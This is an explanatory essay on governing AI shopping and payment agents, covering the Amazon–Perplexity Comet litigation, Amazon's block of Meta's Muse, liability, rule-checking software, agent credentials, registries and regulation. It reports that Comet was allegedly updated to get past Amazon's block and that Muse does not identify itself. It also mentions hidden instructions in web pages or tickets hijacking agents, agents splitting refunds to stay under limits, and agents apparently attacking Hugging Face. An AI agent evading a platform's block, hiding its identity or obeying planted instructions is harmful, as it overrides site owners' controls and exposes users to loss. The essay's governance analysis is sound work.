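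Amazon says the dispute began in November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity tool ordered goods through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, Retail Insight Network reports. Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025 and put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Amazon says in its complaint that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sued on 4 November.

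If the allegation about the update is true, it shows how quickly a vendor can change an agent's behaviour for everyone who uses it. Perplexity could presumably have made Comet identify itself just as fast.

Perplexity answered Amazon's demands with a statement titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". The company said its assistant didn't have to identify itself and called Amazon's letter "a threat to all internet users", Thubron reports in *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent*.

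### What the hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986. Prosecutors can use it against people who break into computers, and victims can use it to sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* sets out what Amazon had to show, namely that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer;
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation;
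- obtained information that way;
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which in practice includes almost any web server;
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The dispute was mostly about who accessed the computer, whether that person was authorised and, if so, by whom.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*).

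Her decision followed a 2016 case about Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook with passwords its users had given it voluntarily. Facebook told the company to stop, and it carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that continuing after Facebook's demand broke the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) points out that no court had applied that reasoning to AI agents before. The reasoning is very favourable to platforms, because it means a letter from Amazon to Perplexity outweighs the consent of every customer who uses Comet.

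The injunction "would have temporarily barred" Comet's assistant from Amazon (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*), but the courts suspended it during the appeal and it never took effect.

### Why the appeals court looked at the user

On 4 August 2026, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously lifted the injunction. They didn't decide whether a customer's permission was enough. They thought Amazon would probably fail at the earlier step of proving that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, and they based this on the route that messages take when Comet shops. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the steps:

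1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as clicking on a product.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then sends the next request to Amazon.

Every request reaches Amazon from the customer's own machine. "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers," the court wrote. Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers directed what the assistant did inside customers' accounts. The court replied that receiving screenshots and sending instructions isn't, by itself, entering a computer.

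The assistant couldn't be the one entering either, which left only the user. The CFAA applies to persons, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person."

The result is less obvious than it sounds. At the hearing, one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested an analogy in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. An analogy closer to the court's decision is a shopper who walks around a store while an adviser gives her directions through an earpiece, so that only the shopper has entered. But the shopper hears each direction and can ignore it, whereas Comet's user may be in another room while the assistant clicks.

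The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they interpret the CFAA the same way in civil cases. If Perplexity's access to Amazon's servers counted as breaking in, the customers who let it in might have committed a crime by helping. The court doubted that Congress intended that result.

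Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the assistant might choose a worse product or price than the customer would have found. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court answered that customers would blame the assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The court also considered Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risks limited.

The EFF, which had supported Perplexity in the appeal, called the decision legally and technically right. McCarthy, who had called the March ruling "shockingly poor", also welcomed the decision but warned that Perplexity might not be "out of the woods just yet".

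### What Amazon did next

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

The lawsuit continued because the appeal had concerned only the temporary order. In a footnote, the court said that its decision didn't stop Amazon from using its terms of service to regulate what customers do. It also left open other claims against Perplexity, including tort claims. A company that defeats a hacking claim can still be liable for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, gives the example of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that this wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a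 judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

However, hiQ had broken an agreement of its own. Comet users' contracts with Amazon don't automatically bind Perplexity, so any Amazon accounts that Perplexity opened or managed could matter.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes it as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The accusation could be serious because the August decision depended heavily on what those servers did, but Amazon still has to prove it.

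Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended complaint. According to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. That would fit the August decision, because an employee who logs in to Amazon is also a user. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Perhaps this is because the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices. The ruling lets the claims continue but doesn't decide them.

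### Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse

Amazon entered a second dispute in September 2026, this time without going to court. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, it began blocking Meta's Muse from its store after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse could shop.

If, as Amazon says, Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, a rule naming Muse in Amazon's robots.txt file wouldn't have matched it. A rule for every unnamed visitor would still have been only a request, so Amazon had to recognise Muse by other means and block it.

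People who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a notice that said continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objected to how Meta had built Muse, but the contract it could cite was with the customer, and the notice's wording reflects that legal problem.

Constantin lists three specific complaints from Amazon:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use its store.
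- Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.
- Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details.

A customer can fix these only by giving up Muse. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of its pages.

Meta had partly answered the complaint about login details when it launched Muse. It said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because these go into secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. This is useful because a model that never receives a password can't be tricked into revealing it. But Amazon complained that Muse stores the details, and Meta's statement doesn't contradict that. The precaution also doesn't stop the agent from making a bad purchase once it has logged in. Meta didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block.

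Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is a little generous to the apps, some of which used to list restaurants without asking. California banned the practice from 2021. That history supports Amazon's view of what the rule should be, but California needed a new law to impose it on the delivery companies.

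Amazon and Meta are business partners, so they may well settle their dispute by negotiation. A bicycle shop that wanted Meta to change Muse would have much less to offer in return.

### Agents that run in the vendor's cloud

Comet runs on the user's computer, but some agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, use a browser on the vendor's servers. If a user asks one of these agents for a bicycle chain through her phone, a computer in a data centre opens the shop's website and receives its pages, and her phone may never contact the shop.

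This matters because the Ninth Circuit began by asking whether Perplexity's computers communicated directly with Amazon's. With a cloud agent, the vendor's computers clearly communicate directly with the shop's. The vendor, unlike its software, is also a person under the CFAA, which covers companies as well as individuals. If a court decided that the vendor had accessed the site, it would have to consider whether the vendor had permission, and the Power Ventures ruling would favour a platform that had told the vendor to stay away.

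A court could still decide that the user is the one entering. In his comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the case with a dispute over Cablevision's remote video recorders. Customers chose which programmes to record, and the copies were stored on Cablevision's equipment. The court held that the customers had made the copies, because they had pressed the button. By the same logic, a person who tells a cloud agent to buy a chain would be the one entering, even though the agent runs on somebody else's machine.

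Goldman's other example supports the opposite conclusion. In 2007, Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats before the public could. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG passed their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several grounds.

Neither case was about AI agents, which have far more discretion than a video recorder that records the programme its user selects. Someone who asks an agent for "a good chain under 30 euros" leaves the vendor's model to choose the product, the seller and perhaps the delivery service. The more the vendor's system decides, the harder it is to treat the user as the only person acting.

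The Ninth Circuit left this question open, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It noted that Comet's assistant can't work "wholly independently" of the user and Perplexity's servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*). Cooley thinks that greater control by the vendor, or direct contact between its servers and the site's, could lead to a different result. In its *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), ZwillGen likewise doesn't read the decision as ruling out that a developer could control an agent enough to access a site itself.

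A vendor might also be liable for someone else's access. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes the airline Ryanair's suit against Booking Holdings over scraping of the login-protected part of Ryanair's site. Booking argued that only whoever performed the access could be liable. The court refused to dismiss the claim and held that a company may be responsible if it directs, induces or controls another party's violation. A platform would still have to show that the other party committed a violation, and a customer who logs in with her own password may not have.

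WSGR Data Advisor, a legal publication, already recommends that vendors avoid the risk by not connecting their own computers directly to the sites their agents visit. The easiest way to do this is to run the agent on the user's machine, as Perplexity does, but platforms have more trouble telling those agents from human users. If vendors follow the advice, the August decision could leave platforms with agents that are harder to recognise and harder to challenge under the CFAA.

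### Who can change, pay and be found

Courts have been deciding whom a platform may sue, which is a separate question from whom it should sanction. A sanction is most useful against someone who can change what the agent does, can pay for the damage, and isn't hard to find.

| Target | Can it change the agent's behaviour? | Can it pay? | Can the platform find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Partly, by giving better instructions, supervising or switching agents | Small losses, usually | Usually at a shop or bank; often not on a forum |
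| Agent vendor | Yes, for all its users at once | Usually, if it is a large company | If the agent identifies itself or the platform recognises it |
| Model developer | Partly, through training | Usually | Often only with the vendor's help |
| The agent's credentials | No, but revoking them stops the agent | No | Yes, if they are separate from the user's password |

The vendor, if an agent has one, is the best target for a sanction. It writes the software around the model, so it can add a spending limit or a robots.txt check without waiting for a better model. Comet's alleged overnight update suggests that such changes can be quick. But vendors are the hardest to reach through a contract, and an open-source agent run at home may not have a vendor that a platform could usefully sanction.

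Principals are easier to find, have agreed to the terms, and have some influence over their agents. Okamoto and colleagues found that purchasing agents broke a rule more often when an employee called the order urgent, so a user can make violations less likely by not rushing the agent. But instructions won't reliably fix an agent that misreads quantities.

The model developer is often also the agent's vendor, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT Agent. When it isn't, blocking every agent that uses the developer's model would punish many people for one vendor's bad software, and a platform usually can't tell which model an agent uses. A complaint to the developer makes more sense when the same fault appears in several vendors' agents.

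Revoking an agent's credentials cuts off its access immediately, though it punishes nobody. A shop that issues each agent its own access token can cancel that token and leave the customer's account open. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the shop has to recognise the agent some other way or lock the customer out too. Separate credentials therefore help honest users as much as they help the platform, but they do little against an agent that can get new ones for free.

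### Whether it is enough to hold users responsible

The simplest policy is to hold the user responsible for whatever the agent does, as Moltbook's terms already do. Jeremy Barnum of JPMorgan Chase similarly warned that customers who share their passwords with an agent may bear the cost of transfers they didn't want.

There is a good case for holding users responsible for their agents' conduct, since they chose the agent, gave it access and get the benefit. If a bank paid for every mistake an agent made, customers would also have less reason to be careful about which agents they trust with their money. IAPP's article notes the basic legal rule that a principal is liable for an agent's conduct, and suggests that users may be the more appropriate target for Amazon too.

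Barnum's warning also has some support in US banking law. Regulation E, which covers electronic payments, protects consumers from most of the cost of unauthorised transfers. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It isn't clear how this rule applies to software. If a court treated an agent as the customer's tool, it might conclude that she had made the transfer herself. The question is hardest when a thief tricks the agent into sending money by hiding instructions on a web page, because the customer never wanted the transfer and the thief never had her password.

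Holding users responsible works best against deliberate abuse. A shopper who told Muse to keep putting a designer handbag in her cart so that nobody else could buy it knew what she was doing, and a suspension would give her a reason to stop.

Suspending customers works much less well against faults in the agent. Suppose 10,000 customers each place one order a month through the same agent, which gets one order in a hundred wrong, and the shop suspends every customer whose agent makes a mistake. After a year, it has suspended about 1,136 people, and the agent still gets one order in a hundred wrong for everyone else. A vendor update that halved the error rate would have prevented more mistakes, and the shop would have kept those customers.

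In theory, users who bear the losses from an agent's mistakes will switch to a better one, and their vendors will have to improve. But users need to notice the difference first. Suppose one agent gets one order in 100 wrong, a rival gets one in 200 wrong, and a typical customer places 48 orders a year. About 62% of the first agent's users and 79% of the rival's will see no mistakes all year. Few people could tell from their own experience which agent was safer. Published test results would help, as would a bank telling its customers which agents caused the most disputed transfers.

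Platforms may not want to punish their customers either. IAPP reports that Amazon at first suspended the accounts of customers who used Perplexity's Comet browser, then reversed that decision. Suspended customers can shop elsewhere, so Amazon risks losing sales that it would keep by suing Perplexity instead. A bank can penalize a customer more easily, because it can refuse a refund without closing the account.

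It can also be hard to establish whose mistake it was. HaystackID, which sells services for handling electronic evidence, points out that the records of what an agent did may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. Suppose a bicycle shop receives an order for ten chains. The customer's conversation with the agent may show that she asked for one, and the provider's log may show where the extra nine came from. Without those records, it is impossible to tell whether the customer typed "10" by accident or the agent misread "1". A rule that always makes the user pay gives the provider no reason to help find out.

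## What would have to change for platform oversight to scale

Many proposals for governing agents would check an action before it happens, so that nobody has to work out who was responsible or undo any damage. For example, if a customer had allowed her agent to spend only €40, a bicycle shop's software could check the agent's order for ten chains against that limit and refuse it before anyone packed it. The shop could then avoid most of the argument over whose mistake the order was. Other proposals would make it easier to find who was responsible, or correct the mistakes that automatic checks make.

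### Rules that software can check

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing an organisation's rules in a form that software can apply to each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. Stockbrokers' systems already check orders against rules in this way. The proposal adds duties that arise when an action goes ahead, and a way to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

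Their fullest example is a payments agent that needs a treasury officer's approval for large payments and has to report some of them to the US financial-crimes authority. A refund rule can have the same structure. Suppose a bicycle shop's customer-service agent works under these rules:

- It may refund up to €100 on its own, and no more.
- As an exception, it may refund more if the shop's manager has approved that refund.
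- It must report any refund over €500 to the bookkeeper within 24 hours.

A customer asks for €700 back on a faulty electric bicycle.

1. The agent's model produces a request to pay the refund. The checking software intercepts the request and extracts who is acting, what the action is and what it applies to.
2. The software finds that €700 is over the limit, so it looks for an approval. The rule names the manager as the only person whose approval counts. A customer's assurance that "the manager said yes" has no effect.
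3. If the manager has signed an approval, the exception outranks the limit and the payment goes through. Otherwise, the software blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
4. Because the refund is over €500, the software also records the duty to report it. If no report has arrived after 24 hours, it alerts a person.

| Refund | Manager's approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €60 | No | Paid |
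| €240 | No | Blocked |
| €240 | Yes | Paid |
| €700 | Yes | Paid, with a report due within 24 hours |

The software decides whether to allow each action without input from the model. Someone who hides instructions in a support ticket may get the agent to request a forbidden refund, but the software still won't pay it. If the software crashes or can't find a rule that allows the action, the action doesn't go through. For the rules the software covers, the number of violations before a sanction should therefore fall to zero, however fast the agent works.

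The software also records which version of the rules it applied. Joshi and colleagues want this because companies tend to relax an agent's limits gradually, until a cautious pilot project has powers that nobody decided to give it. If the €100 limit is part of the rules, raising it leaves a record.

Their prototype takes less than 10 milliseconds per check. At that speed, checking 100 million actions a day would take about 278 hours of computing, which a dozen copies of the software running around the clock could handle. This speed doesn't show that the checks reduce violations. The prototype only simulates checking signatures on approvals, and the researchers are still working to connect it to the systems that companies use to run agents. The market experiment in which fines reduced collusion is better evidence that enforcement changes what agents do.

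Writing the rules will probably take more work than running them. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing them takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, which a bicycle shop won't have. They suggest that a language model could translate ordinary policies into formal rules, with other software checking the result. Rules that cover whole categories would also save work. If a shop bans automatic refunds on safety equipment, the ban covers a helmet it starts selling next year, as long as someone puts the helmet in that category.

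The duty to report is harder to enforce than the payment limit, because the software can stop a payment but can't make the agent write a report. For a simple duty like this one, the shop could have its payment system send the report instead.

### What such rules miss

An agent that can't refund €700 may still be able to make seven refunds of €100. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the similar example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which together look like an attempt to stay under a reporting threshold.

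A running total solves this problem if the shop thinks of it in advance, for instance by limiting refunds to €100 per customer per month. For patterns nobody has thought of, Marín and Chaudhary propose comparing an agent's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and tightening its limits if the two diverge. They have written the software but haven't yet measured how well it works.

Rules about meaning, such as a ban on misleading descriptions, are harder for software to check. Schneider writes in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that he has begun to doubt his long-held preference for rules that software applies mechanically, partly because people find ways to obey a clear rule while defeating its purpose. He suggests that a community could write a constitution in plain language and have an AI agent interpret it, perhaps with a vote that can overrule the agent.

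A volunteer-run forum could set this up without a specialist in logic. But the agent might decide two similar cases differently, and Schneider concedes that using AI in governance probably means people spend their time managing bots instead. It seems sensible to use fixed checks for money and leave questions of meaning to people or to software they supervise.

A shop can apply these checks to every action its own agent takes, but only to the requests a visiting agent sends to the shop's site.

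### How many reviewers a platform would still need

Suppose automatic checks cut the share of actions a platform sends to human reviewers from 0.5% to 0.1%. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a real platform could achieve this reduction. As before, each case takes three minutes and reviewers work eight hours a day without a break.

| Actions per day | Share sent to people | Cases per day | Reviewers needed |
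|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5% | 500,000 | 3,125 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 625 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 6,250 |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 100,000 | 625 |

The checks reduce the number of reviewers the platform needs from 3,125 to 625. If activity then grows tenfold, the platform needs 6,250, twice as many as before the checks. To keep the number at 625, it would have to cut the share of cases that people review to 0.01%.

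That second cut would probably be harder than the first, because software would already be handling the easy cases. The remaining cases might also take longer to review. If each took six minutes, the platform would need 1,250 reviewers rather than 625.

Automatic checks reduce the workload, but they don't stop it from growing with activity. To stop that growth, the platform would have to keep turning common disputes into new rules, or agents would have to break fewer rules.

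### Credentials that say what a customer allowed

A shop can't check whether a customer approved an order if it sees only a login with her password. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes an agent logging in this way as impersonation rather than delegation. The shop's records will attribute the order to the customer even if the agent made the mistake. A separate, delegated credential identifies the agent, specifies what the customer allows it to do, and can expire or be cancelled without affecting her password.

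The best-known scheme of this kind is the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. Meta and Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents, introduced it in October 2026 with Walmart, Stripe, Shopify and others, as reported in The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. At a bicycle shop, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads a file on the shop's website that lists what agents can do there and how.
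2. It starts as a guest, which may be enough to ask whether a chain is in stock.
3. To use the customer's account, it sends her to the shop's own login page, or uses credentials she has already set up. She chooses whether it may only view the account or also make changes.
4. The shop gives the agent a session tied to the agent's cryptographic key. A thief who copies the session's token can't use it without the key.

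The Personal Agent Protocol's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, presents the protocol as a middle way between blocking an agent and letting it do anything its user can. It would address two failures that have made platforms wary: agents don't identify themselves, and they collect customers' passwords.

It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the order for ten chains, because permission to make changes covers ten chains as well as one. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, a company announcement, describes a stricter method in which the customer sees the exact terms on her own device and signs them. If the agent then changes the amount or the recipient, the signature is no longer valid. This also gives the shop evidence in a dispute, but only if the customer reads what she signs.

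A customer could instead set a limit in advance, such as €50 on bicycle parts this week, and approve only purchases that exceed it. In Help Net Security's example, an agent finds a flight overnight, holds the fare and asks its owner to approve the total in the morning.

Companies have signed up for Poppy quickly. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reported that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others had joined as design partners, and by mid-November there were more than 100. Sierra said that every Shopify shop now publishes the file automatically and that Meta's Muse looks for it on every site. But on 17 November, PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) found that three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury had files for version 0.4, which an agent built only for the new version 1.0 can't use. Signed approvals and payments tied to them were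 still planned features.

The technical overhead is small. Chowdhury's protocol, which checks an agent's signature, permission and stated purpose, added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request in his tests. The protocol also gives the agent a signed receipt for each request and keeps the receipts in a log where later changes can be detected. If a shop and a vendor disagree about what an agent requested, they can consult the log instead of relying on each other's word. The log doesn't include what the customer told the agent, so the vendor still has to keep its own records.

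A credential scheme is useful only if both merchants and agent vendors adopt it. Merchants have a reason to, since PYMNTS found that only 23% of them can clearly identify AI-driven traffic. Vendors may need an incentive, as they do with signed requests.

### Payment networks and India's pause

Companies that process payments are building their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol verifies an agent's identity, and Mastercard has a framework for accepting payments from agents. Business Standard reports that, according to Google, its Agent Payments Protocol can limit an agent's spending, set conditions on its purchases, and create a record linking the user, the merchant and the payment processor. These schemes overlap, and poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison of them, predicts that some will merge or fade away. Until then, a small shop may have to support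 several or pay another company to do it.

India planned something closer to a national system. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, the country's main network for instant payments. Its Unified Agentic Protocol would let registered agents make small payments without asking the user each time. NPCI had intended to launch it at a conference in Mumbai in September 2026 but put it on hold the night before. Kawale (2026), in *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards*, cites five people aware of the decision. The protocol still needed the central bank's clearance, and NPCI wanted to work more on user protection and on who is liable when an agent goes wrong. Sources expected this to take a few months.

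The delay suggests that the technology is ahead of the rules on liability. India already had much of the technology it needed. One UPI feature lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, and another sets money aside for later purchases. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that banks limit the amount set aside to about $105 for up to 90 days, although they could change this for agents.

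A cap like that protects users even if every other safeguard fails, because a faulty agent that can spend only the reserved money can't lose more than $105 before its owner has to set aside more. NPCI would hold logs to verify that an agent is trustworthy but wouldn't receive data on purchases, according to a source cited in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol* (Kawale, 2026).

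### Registries that share revocations

An agent banned by one shop can go to the next. Suppose the agent from the earlier examples breaks a rule 600 times an hour and each shop takes 9.6 minutes to stop it. If it visits 50 shops one after another, it commits 4,800 violations. If the first shop reports it to a shared registry, and the other shops receive the report within an hour, the total is about 700. (This assumes that the agent can't return under a new name.)

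NPCI plans a registry to identify, screen and verify agents making UPI payments, and the registry might later cover cards and bills. NDTV Profit's *NPCI Plans Vetting System For AI-Driven UPI Transactions*, citing Reuters, adds that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have created registries for shopping agents. But a registry run by a company with its own agent could favour that agent, so shops might prefer an independent operator.

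Cloudflare already does something similar for the websites it protects. It verifies bots that identify themselves reliably and follow sites' instructions, and it can withdraw verification from bots that misuse content. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, Chowdhury notes, so losing verification can affect a bot on many sites at once.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much harm shared revocation of agents prevents. Email is the closest precedent. Providers share lists of addresses that send spam, which makes it harder for spammers to move from one provider to another, but innocent senders can end up on the lists too. A registry is useful because it spreads reports quickly, but it spreads mistaken reports just as quickly. If one shop wrongly reports an agent, the agent's owner may lose access to all 50.

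A registry needs to record exactly what a platform has revoked. Cancelling one customer's permission stops one agent, while cancelling the vendor's key stops every customer's agent, including thousands that have done nothing wrong. Cancelling the key may be justified if the vendor's software is dangerous, but not because one user tried to commit fraud.

Shared revocations also conflict with privacy. Because Chowdhury's tokens use a different pseudonym on each site, two shops can't tell that they have banned the same fraudster. The service that issued the tokens could link the two bans and stop issuing tokens to that person, but this would give it a lot of power over who can use an agent at all.

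### What vendors would have to do

Vendors can see things that platforms can't. For example, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A useful duty would require vendors to look for repeated violations by their agents, keep records of what the agents did, and answer platforms' complaints by a deadline. This would mainly help small platforms, which have little leverage over vendors. Vendors would pay for staff and storage, and probably pass some of the cost on to users.

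European law doesn't yet contain such a duty. The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or assessing creditworthiness, and an agent that buys bicycle chains wouldn't normally count as high-risk. The EU has also delayed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Even for high-risk agents, the Act leaves gaps that Gardhouse and colleagues think will matter. The company that builds the system has to make human oversight possible, for example with a stop button. The organisation that uses the system has to monitor it, but the Act doesn't clearly require that organisation to put the builder's oversight measures in place. Builders have to report serious incidents if they can establish that the system caused them, but the cause is difficult to establish when an accident involves one company's model,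 another's software and a third's website.

Developers of the most capable models have further obligations, with details in a voluntary code of practice. The code lists ways to identify agents and monitor incidents as possible safeguards but doesn't require them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta hasn't, even though it is helping to lead the Personal Agent Protocol.

A shop that believes a vendor has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, but the Act doesn't oblige the vendor to answer the shop. The EU could add that obligation without deciding which agents are high-risk. That question is difficult; a study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

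The United States has less guidance on agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks remain responsible for those systems but have not been told how to control them. A centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has started an initiative on standards for agents.

Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. It covers systems that plan over several steps to reach a goal, so a shop's refund agent would qualify. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework written for agentic AI, and notes that neither the EU nor the US has one. The Singapore framework is guidance, so it doesn't create the binding duty that platforms lack. China's payment industry association,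 which the central bank supervises, has also released guidelines on the identification, security and risk management of agents that make payments.

### Appeals outside the platform

Automatic checks will sometimes stop people who have done nothing wrong. If a platform checks 100 million actions a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it makes 10,000 mistakes a day. Marín and Chaudhary also warn that a system with little data about a group may set strict limits for its members, block more of their transactions, and then treat those blocks as evidence that the group is risky. Their software compares the rates at which it blocks different groups, but someone still has to act on the result.

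Some mistakes need correcting within minutes, such as when a fraud filter rejects an agent's genuine order. The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents* describes one remedy. Sardine, which sells fraud prevention, lets a merchant text the customer a link, valid for five minutes, to confirm that the order is hers. This may save the order if she is awake, but she will miss the link if her agent shops overnight.

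Users need a proper way to appeal a closed account or a registry entry, preferably to someone outside the platform. A platform that judges its own decisions may be reluctant to admit mistakes, and it may compete with the agent it blocked. One model is Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users of larger online platforms take many disputes about removed content and suspended accounts to a certified outside body. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, but the decision isn't binding.

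Article 21 mainly covers what users post, so it may not help someone whose agent can't get through a checkout. It probably doesn't cover an airline that cancels a booking. Lawmakers would have to extend Article 21 to such cases, or a registry could make independent appeal a condition of membership.

Appeals would use up some of the labor saved by automation. On the illustrative platform above, software settles 400,000 cases a day and replaces 2,500 human reviewers. Suppose it gets 1% of cases wrong, everyone affected appeals, and an independent reviewer spends 30 minutes on each appeal. The 4,000 daily appeals would require 250 reviewers, a tenth of the number replaced. At a 10% error rate, appeals would require 2,500 reviewers and cancel out the saving. Automated checks therefore have to be fairly accurate for a platform to staff a fair appeals process and still save labor.

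### Agents with no vendor

None of the duties on vendors would help with an agent that someone builds from open-source software and runs on a laptop with a downloaded model. Chowdhury acknowledges that his protocol can't force such an agent to sign its requests.

His reply is to make signing worthwhile. A site could leave its public pages open to everyone but require a signature for pages that are expensive to serve or reserved for subscribers. Someone who runs an agent at home could create a key and sign its requests. Help Net Security reports that Descope's version of the Personal Agent Protocol identifies agents without requiring them to register first. The Indian scheme was expected to include agents from platforms such as OpenClaw as well as ChatGPT and Claude.

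A key doesn't make an unknown agent trustworthy, so a shop could start it on a low spending limit, as it might a new customer, and raise the limit after several orders without problems. The account and payment card used for those orders would still identify somebody who can cover a small loss.

The signing scheme works much less well on a forum where anyone can open an account for free, because anyone running an agent can ignore the scheme and pass the agent off as a person. The forum then has to rely on rate limits, filters and entry costs. Better credentials may still help indirectly. If most honest agents identify themselves, moderators can spend more time on suspicious accounts that don't.

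### Anonymity and large companies

Schemes that identify agents can also identify their owners. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, with rate limits instead of blanket bans, but also that each request should state who that person is. Sardine's system can pass on a customer's device ID, IP address, email and phone number. A shop may need some of this to investigate fraud, but a forum about a medical condition doesn't, and people might stop asking questions there if they had to provide it.

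Most checks don't require identifying an agent's owner. A news site only needs to know that the owner subscribes, which a pseudonymous token can prove, although a shop that sells one discounted helmet per household has to know which household is buying. Platforms that want to track offenders will be tempted to ask for more information than they need, so the standard or the law would probably have to limit what they can request.

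Large companies may benefit most from these schemes. Meta is helping to write rules that its own agent will have to follow, and Target's list of approved agents already favours well-known vendors. Small vendors can add a signature cheaply, but each platform still decides whose signatures to accept. An open standard gives a new vendor a way to apply but doesn't guarantee that any platform will let its agent in.

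Small websites similarly depend on outside companies. Chowdhury found that every system in use that enforces rules on AI visitors, rather than just stating them, requires a site to send its traffic through a particular company. His alternative runs on a site's own server and takes about 600 lines of code, so a small site such as a bicycle forum could enforce its own rules if it had a capable volunteer.
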